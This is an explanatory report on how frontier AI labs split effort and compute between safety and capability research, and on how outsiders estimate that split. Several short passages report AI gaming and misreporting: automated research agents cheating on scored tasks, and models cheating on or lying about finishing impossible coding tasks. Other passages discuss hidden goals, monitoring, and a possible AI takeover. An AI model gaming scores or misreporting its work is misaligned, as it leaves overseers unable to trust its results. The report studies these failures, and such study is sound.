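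The 2024 correlations describe the models of the time and don't show that capability caused the differences. Developers can change the pattern by training against a particular failure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The experiment excluded any method that lowered the other models' scores on tests of general abilities. Those tests might have missed some losses, but the result suggests a lab can make a model safer without making it more capable.

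A single ratio of safety work to capability work is therefore a poor measure of progress, and anyone who estimates one needs a rule for counting work that serves both goals. But the overlap doesn't make all safety work redundant. A lab could identify failures that persist or get worse as its models improve, and move effort towards those.

### Building AI researchers first

*Research acceleration* also describes OpenAI's plan to automate research. OpenAI writes that "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." It has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time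 for every working day of human labour.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a strong case for this kind of plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Making superintelligence safe could take an enormous amount of work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. An AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researcher first and use its help.

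Someone could argue that labs should put almost all their effort into reaching that point, because a year of human safety research now might be worth less than a week of AI research later. OpenAI and Carlsmith don't argue this. OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and Carlsmith thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important.

AI labour can certainly be cheap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

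score = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak teacher)

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

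In the August experiment, Claude closed 85% of the gap between a small model's score for deception and a perfect score, averaged over several runs. Proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favored Claude, which could test and revise its methods and submitted more than 150 attempts in one run, while the humans couldn't revise their proposals. Claude also did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

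A further test used a model much closer to a real product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, closed 65% of its safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and Pachocki warns that training a model on very hard goals can undermine its good behaviour.

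### Checking research that AI produces

In both experiments, Claude had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the August experiment, gives measurable success as a reason for choosing the task. Even with clear scores, some agents cheated. In the earlier experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the August experiment, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

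Capability researchers can usually train a model and measure whether it has improved. Much of safety research has no comparable measure. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to judge what indirect evidence, such as an honesty test, implies about its behaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to sabotage the work. People often misjudge such evidence too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch.

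Training on human approval rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own results on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples.

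Combining evidence is another problem. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise them to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the odds are only 2 to 1, leaving about a 33% chance. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share flaws.

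Before a lab can trust safety research done by AI systems, it needs good evidence that those systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals, or a way to get sound work from them even if they are. It must also be able to judge research that can't be scored simply, and to estimate how much different results share the same weaknesses.

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues that labs can automate alignment research in stages. He thinks much of this research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. AI could do much of this experimental work first, including research on how to check the more conceptual work that experiments can't settle. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the leading approaches to checking AI's work still have unsolved problems. For example, researchers have proposed having two AIs debate a claim so that a human can judge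 a simpler question, but existing versions don't work well when different pieces of evidence share hidden flaws.

Even on Carlsmith's view, labs need some ways to check research done by AI before they hand much of their research over to it. Developing these checks is safety work, and labs can't leave it all to the AI whose work they need to check. The plan to automate research is therefore a good reason to prioritize this work, but it does little to justify postponing safety work in general.

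### How long labs would have

Faster safety research doesn't help much if capability research speeds up just as quickly. Suppose AI makes both ten times as fast. In six months, a lab would do five years' worth of each. If careful checking limited safety research to four times its current speed, the lab would do only two years' worth of safety research in that time, alongside five years' worth of capability research.

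Safety research could well speed up less than capability research. Pachocki says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and capability research usually has clearer measures of success. OpenAI has chosen not to prioritise improving its models at mathematics research because it sees recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research as more urgent. Those priorities could speed up capability research as well as safety research. For safety to catch up, a lab would probably have to slow its capability research or give safety most of its AI labour.

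In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI increasingly in their safety work. Checking everything the AI did would slow them down, she said, but leaving it unchecked could give it the power to take over. She thought the period between AI automating AI research and AI becoming uncontrollably powerful might last a year or less. According to the summary of *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, no company had at the time committed to moving a specific fraction of its AI labour to safety during that period.

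Without such a commitment, the labour could easily go to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the chips assigned to one kind of training research on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable under new restrictions and will naturally shift to other research. A lab that moved its automated researchers to safety would have to resist reassigning them, while its competitors could keep using theirs to build more capable models.

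## The case that labs can shift only together or under a rule

A lab that moves computing power from capability research to safety is likely to fall behind competitors that don't. Those competitors still benefit from its safety work, because they can copy published research and are also less likely to suffer from a disaster. Many people who want more effort on safety therefore think a lab will make a large shift only if its rivals have to make it too.

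### Why no lab wants to go first

In a simple example, five similar labs could each give up capability research worth $100 million to do safety work. Each lab's safety work would save every lab, including itself, $50 million in expected losses from accidents. A lab that acted alone would lose $50 million overall. If all five acted, each would give up $100 million and save $250 million, gaining $150 million overall. But a lab that left the work to the other four would gain $200 million and give up nothing, so even a sincere agreement might not last without enforcement.

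The labs' finances add to the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars and need steadily better models to justify those valuations. They also risk losing customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is a mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how many precautions to take:

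1. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
2. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it isn't safe, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.
4. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

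Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level *s*, the second team can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and it could then expect a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. It has no reason to do this as long as:

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

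The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/*e* without provoking its rival into overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2.

Both teams would do better if the leader took full precautions and the second team let it win, because the leader would then get 1 and the second team 0.5. But the deal would need enforcement, because the second team could break it by overtaking with a safety level just below 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8.

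Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both make a disaster more likely, and that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates proposals to make labs disclose how they use their compute, although regulators would need that information to check that labs were following a rule.

The model assumes that one team wins everything and that all precautions slow a team down. Real labs sell competing products at the same time, and some safety work attracts customers. The model shows why a safer arrangement can be unstable, but not how large a lead a real lab would need.

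A leader in the model takes full precautions on its own if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Real leads may be too short for this. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

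In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow capability research so that prevention could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, similarly misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

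He proposed three steps, which labs and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

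Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic is "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in its own safety reports. The second step needs other companies to take part and, for some kinds of coordination, government support to overcome legal obstacles. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed a narrower scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, in which labs would pause together when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities.

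Amodei wants labs to use the time gained to work on alignment. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little use for a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study, but he calls current models a "gold mine of insight". He also wants time for outside evaluators to confirm that safeguards work, and for the public to debate how AI should be used.

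Sam Altman backed him the same day. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing.

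President Trump rejected slowing down. On 29 September, he and six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

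Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a longer wait under a law than Anthropic would try alone. The law should stop labs from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the model's first 60 to 90 days, he suggested, while Anthropic itself would try waiting 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's version by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

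Amodei still thinks one lab can influence the others, through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Recruitment probably works best for spreading practices that are easy to copy. A lab that moved a large share of its compute to safety would give up a lot, and the labs that held back would gain from it.

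### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Slowing capability research doesn't guarantee more safety research, because a lab could use the spare chips for something else. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to solve this by setting minimum shares. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four tentative options for the US government:

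- **A pause.** Labs temporarily stop improving frontier models, for example because the government requires them to use all their compute for customers.
- **Compute shares.** At least 70% of a lab's compute serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to transparent safety research, leaving no more than 5% for capability research.
- **Older models for research.** Labs may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
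- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate the risk from each lab's work, and the lab has to keep it below a limit.

The group recommends starting with the simpler options and choosing either compute shares or the nine-month rule. Compute shares would be a drastic change for a lab that had been splitting its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. Compute for customers would rise by 40%, while capability research would fall from a little under half of total compute to 5%.

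To enforce a minimum for safety research, a regulator would normally have to tell safety work from capability work, which is often impossible. The AI Futures Project would instead require labs to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that secretly used this compute for capability research would pay for all of that research and then have to share the results with its competitors. This would discourage cheating for the same reason labs are reluctant to fund safety research, which is that the lab paying for the work gets little private benefit from it.

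But a lab might keep its most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs spent it all on capabilities, and raising it once the rules work. It would also forbid labs from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, because they could otherwise have nominal customers do capability research for them. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its compute.

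A fixed compute share also has the drawback of gaining most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. The nine-month rule comes closer to this, since it allows faster progress at first and slower progress later.

In principle, a risk ceiling would be better still, because it would slow labs down only when that made them safer. The group's example is a limit of about 1% existential risk per company per month, in a scenario where pacing reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. But assessors would have to estimate these risks in advance, under pressure from the companies, and nobody has a dependable way to do this.

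The group's members disagree about whether to pace aggressively now, but all favour starting by the time AI can fully automate coding. They would also test a safety minimum of 5–20% straight away. A later plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), proposed capping capability research at 15% of compute. Larsen and Dean estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They thought this was probably too little to prevent a takeover unless governments used the time to agree on something more durable.

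### Waiting for a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government prepare for a shift but encourage one only if the danger becomes serious. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and compute away from that research. Some would go to serving customers and building new applications, and some to making AI safer or society better able to withstand its effects.

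IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop guidelines in advance, including on how labs should divide resources between capability research and work on alignment, monitoring and control. IFP says it isn't arguing for a reallocation now, and that AI could still advance much faster than today under this kind of pacing.

If labs wait for a threshold before slowing down, they avoid slowing down needlessly if the risks never appear. IFP thinks that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on thresholds, since those who expect slow progress would expect labs never to reach them. But the plan depends on someone recognising the danger in time and acting on it. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees a milestone has passed, AI might have reached even more dangerous ones, or the government might have changed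 its mind.

Fixed shares would suffer less from that problem because they would already be in force. But a government that adopted them early would have to justify them before it could show that the danger was real. A government could both make IFP's preparations and run the AI Futures Project's trial of a small safety minimum. The trial would give it practice in moving compute before it had to do so in an emergency.

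### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers must also test their models, publish a summary of the results, and release system cards, which describe each model's capabilities and risks.

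SB 53 doesn't require developers to devote a minimum amount of money, staff or compute to safety. A lab with a small safety team could comply, provided the team did what the lab promised in its published framework. IFP also notes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to a duty to fund safety. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to give the people who manage large-scale risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The appropriate amount depends on the level of risk, and the code sets no percentage. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce these risks whether or not they sign.

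A regulator could use the European wording to challenge a lab that gave its safety team almost no compute. The wording would be much harder to use against a lab that gave safety 5% of its compute when critics wanted 25%, because the regulator would have to show that 5% was inappropriate for the risk. The White House is considering making its own accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the accord's audits and board oversight don't require a particular split of compute either.

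### Rivals outside the agreement

A US rule wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which could catch up while American labs slowed down. Mills quotes Trump's position as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if US labs stopped. Chinese labs make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American discoveries, so they would slow down too. The US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The group adds that US labs can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China a more powerful model to steal.

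These replies support a slowdown of about a year. Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a domestic rule could achieve a lot. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the US was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

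### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

Karpf objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to regulate, and that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself. A leading lab could gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, or from a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

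Amodei has since written that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, rather than any one lab or company, should decide the pace of AI. These statements answer part of the objection, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still lobby over the details.

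Even a rule that treats every lab the same can favour the leaders. If every lab could use at most 5% of its compute for capability research, a lab with twice as much compute as its rival would still have twice as much for that research. A young company might also struggle to find enough customers to use 70% of its compute. In the first half of 2025, for example, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent about twenty times as much on research compute as on serving customers. A US rule wouldn't cover Z.ai, but an American company at the same stage would need an exemption or a gradual start.

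Fixed shares have one advantage over risk assessments. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could more easily use subjective judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the assessor was biased.

### Customers' access to AI

Labs can find compute for safety research without taking it from customers. The AI Futures Project and IFP would both move resources from capability research to safety and to customers. People could then use more of the AI that already exists, but they would wait longer for better models and for any medical or scientific advances those models made possible. Other plans could take compute from customers, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models when that would hurt customers less than taking it from capability research.

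## Estimating the ratio from staff, publications and accounts

Enforcing a minimum safety share, or telling whether a lab is moving towards one, requires measuring the share. Labs seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it from the number of people who do safety work, the topics of a lab's published research, or its financial accounts. These methods can give very different estimates for the same lab.

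### Counting safety staff

Labs don't publish lists of their safety staff. Someone estimating the number typically starts with the people named on a lab's safety papers, adds those whose professional profiles mention safety, and checks the result against anything the company has said about the size of its teams. Dividing by total headcount gives the safety share. When the evidence doesn't show what fraction of a team works on safety, they have to guess.

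The newest count of safety staff at the leading labs dates from March 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated for Bloomberg that 373 people at four labs were responsible for making AI safe, a figure she called rough. They made up about 3.4% of the labs' staff, which implies a combined workforce of about 11,000. The number varied widely between companies. Press reports put it at roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

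The tally has no stated definition of a safety role, and the definition can change the result severalfold. Take an imaginary lab with 4,000 employees, 150 of whom do alignment research or test models for dangerous capabilities:

- Counting only those 150 people gives a safety share of 3.8%.
- Adding 100 people who protect the model's weights, 50 who work on policy and 150 who work on product safety gives 11.3%.
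- Dividing the original 150 by the lab's 1,000 researchers, and leaving out its other employees, gives 15%.

Which staff to count depends on the question. Product-safety staff prevent harm, for example by stopping a chatbot from encouraging someone to hurt themselves, so they belong in a count of everyone who works to prevent harm, but most don't belong in a count of people researching catastrophic risk. Policy staff are harder to classify, because the same team may help write safety rules and lobby against the ones its employer opposes.

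Under any given definition, these counts are probably too low, because they miss people who never publish, recent hires, and engineers who spend part of their week on safety. Counts of the whole field, which reached about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (600 of them technical), have the same problem. One compiler first estimated that there were under 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, then raised the estimate to over 100 after finding people the first count had missed. Some errors make the lab counts too high, since safety papers also list outside collaborators and people who have since left the lab.

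The share can also fall because a lab hires more salespeople. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in openings for "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling products and getting customers to use them. If a lab with 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees hired 500 salespeople, its safety share would fall from 10% to 6.7%, even though the balance between safety and capability research hadn't changed. Counts also go out of date quickly. Within days of Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount during 2026.

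Headcounts will become less informative as AI does more of the research. A lab could move half of its AI agents from capability research to safety, or the other way round, without changing its staff figures.

### Counting publications

Research papers and blog posts are easier to count than people, because labs put them on public websites with dates and titles. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used them to estimate safety's share of research at three labs:

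1. He collected the title and date of every item on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of publications.
2. He gave each title to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else.
3. He counted an item as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to 1, and as other work if it rounded down to 0.
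4. For each company, he fitted a curve showing how the probability that a new item was about safety changed over time.

| Lab | Items counted | Period | Trend in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023 onwards | Rising slightly |

The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke most. He concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. He also offered a more innocent explanation: the amount of safety research may not have changed, but the teams behind products such as Claude Code may have started publishing more.

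Anthropic averaged only about 17 posts a year, and OpenAI about six. If half of a year's posts were about safety, the 90% margin of error, treating each post as an independent draw, would be about 20 percentage points either way for Anthropic and about 34 for OpenAI. Fitting a curve helps by pooling evidence from neighbouring years, but Finke noted that the companies' 90% confidence intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

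Rounding adds another error. If the model gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate would be four safety papers, but Finke's method would count none. Titles alone can also be misleading, especially for work that serves both safety and capability.

Finke cross-posted the analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, to the forum LessWrong. A reader there pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't searched. Leaving them out makes his estimate of Anthropic's safety share too low. It could also have created part of the downward trend, if Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that site over the years. Finke accepted the point and said he would need to produce a second version.

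The most serious objection is that labs publish much of their safety work and keep most of their capability work secret. A reader argued that the important figure is safety's share of research on frontier language models, and that nobody can work it out from public sources because labs publish so little of that research. Finke replied that he would have expected at least the successful results to be published after six months or so. The reader answered that frontier labs rarely share anything that would help improve frontier models.

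Secrecy can change the result greatly. Suppose one in ten of a lab's projects is about safety. If the lab publishes 80% of its safety projects and 10% of the others, safety makes up 47% of its publications. If it then starts publishing 20% of the others, the figure drops to 31%, although its researchers are doing the same work. A falling share like Anthropic's could therefore mean the company had become more open about its products.

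Google DeepMind's figures have a different bias. The lab does a lot of scientific work outside language models, which it can publish without helping its competitors, and this lowers safety's share of its papers. Finke thought DeepMind's figure was still the best guide to how researchers spent their time, because a paper index is more complete than a company blog. But he knew safety researchers there who said it was becoming harder to get resources or permission to publish, so some of its safety work is probably missing too.

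Finke suggested using preprints instead of blog posts and weighting each one by its number of authors. Then a paper that took thirty people a year would no longer count the same as a short post by two people. This would make the labs easier to compare, but it would still leave out the research they keep secret.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of all AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. This is a poor benchmark for a lab because universities publish most of the capability research they finish, which lowers safety's share of their publications, while labs keep more of their capability research secret.

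Publication counts therefore probably overstate safety's share of the labs' research on frontier models, by an unknown amount. They are better evidence of how much safety research a lab makes public, which matters because competitors and universities can build on it.

### Reading the accounts

Financial accounts cover everything a company spends, including on secret work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, made the lab's finances much easier to study when it appeared on 26 October.

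Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up about 53% of those costs, compared with about 70% in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

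Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that the company spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. This change helps explain how the company could afford more research, but not how it divided that research between safety and capability.

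#### Where the 73% comes from

Gan used the financial statements in the filing to estimate what share of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. He put it at no more than 38% in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and serving people who use Claude for free.

The company's profit margin allows a rough check. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, drew attention to a margin of 85%. If this means that serving paying customers cost 15% of first-half revenue, then:

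15% × $16.286 billion ≈ $2.44 billion

$2.44 billion ÷ $8.945 billion ≈ 27%

The 27% is a maximum, probably because the cost of serving customers includes expenses besides computing power, such as payment processing and support. Outsiders seem able to get fairly close without a filing, since Epoch AI's estimate from press reports implied 40%, only slightly above Gan's 2025 maximum of 38%.

However, the 73% includes compute used for things other than research. If free users took 10% of compute spending and Anthropic's staff used another 3% for office work, research would get about 60%. Gan accepts that research's true share could be lower than his figure for this reason.

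#### Whether the filing gives an amount for safety

Published analyses of the filing give no figure for safety. Gan needed one for his model, so he relied on Anthropic's separate one-week estimate that safety took 6% of research compute. Anthropic may not have an annual figure to publish, since it describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan concludes that labs don't yet keep the records an auditor would need to check a safety share.

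Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't require it to spend any particular amount on safety, so its legal form doesn't help in estimating the ratio.

The filing may also understate how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible. A company seeking investors has an obvious reason to do this.

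Even if a lab labels every expense correctly, its accounts understate what it gives up for safety because they don't record lost sales as a safety expense. Anthropic reports that it has delayed releases and limited access to models so that its safety measures could keep up. If a lab released a model three weeks late for safety reasons and lost $100 million of sales each week, the delay would have cost it $300 million, but its accounts would show only lower revenue.

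#### Accounts sorted by supplier

Less is public about OpenAI's finances. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises an audited OpenAI statement for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. The statement lists revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

Anthropic's filing has similar detail about suppliers. Parekh counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, including about $161 billion for Google's chips through Broadcom and $115 billion with Google Cloud. An analyst can use such figures to see which suppliers get the money and roughly how fast a lab is growing, but not how the lab divides its compute between capability and safety work. Microsoft charges OpenAI the same for a chip whether OpenAI uses it to make a model more capable or to study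 how the model might deceive people.

Analysts also have to divide safety spending by the right total. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash loss from revaluing financial instruments as the company became more valuable. A hypothetical $500 million of safety spending in that period would have been 2.9% of operating costs, but about 0.5% if the total also included the revaluation and the company's other accounting losses.

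### One lab with three safety shares

Estimates from staff, papers and money can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a hypothetical lab might employ 1,000 people at an average cost of $500,000 each and spend $2 billion a year in total.

| | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Published papers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Cost of staff | $50 million | $450 million | 10% |
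| Cost of compute | $50 million | $1,450 million | 3.3% |
| Total spending | $100 million | $1,900 million | 5% |

The safety share is higher when measured by papers than by staff because the safety team publishes far more per person. Its 100 members publish 40 papers a year, or 0.4 each, while the other 900 employees publish 60, or about 0.07 each. Some of those 900 sell products or run the offices, and many of the researchers among them aren't allowed to publish.

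The share is lower by money because safety staff use less compute. The lab spends $500,000 on compute for each of them and about $1.6 million for each of its other employees. Compute makes up three-quarters of the budget, so it has three times as much influence on the result as staff costs:

25% × 10% + 75% × 3.3% ≈ 5%

The same decision would also affect the three figures differently. If the lab stopped publishing everything except safety research, safety's share of its papers would rise to 100%, while its shares of staff and money would stay the same. If the lab doubled its spending on compute for everything except safety, safety's share of money would fall to 2.9%, while its shares of staff and papers would stay the same.

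The 10% is the share of the lab's staff who work on safety, the 40% is the share of its published research that is about safety, and the 5% is the share of its budget that goes to safety. An outsider could estimate the first two for a real lab, but would struggle with the budget share because it depends mainly on how the lab divides its compute between safety and everything else.

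## Estimating the ratio from computing power

A lab's own records are the only good evidence of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability research. According to Gan, a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since both involve training and running models. Even with full records, the ratio depends on how the lab classifies its work, and outsiders need some way to check those classifications.

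### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that labs measure how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Of the compute used for research that AI led, about 12% went to safety.

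Anthropic rates how automated its work is on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI devised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, explains that AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The 12% is therefore roughly the share of compute used in AI-led research that went to safety. It doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's safety research AI does.

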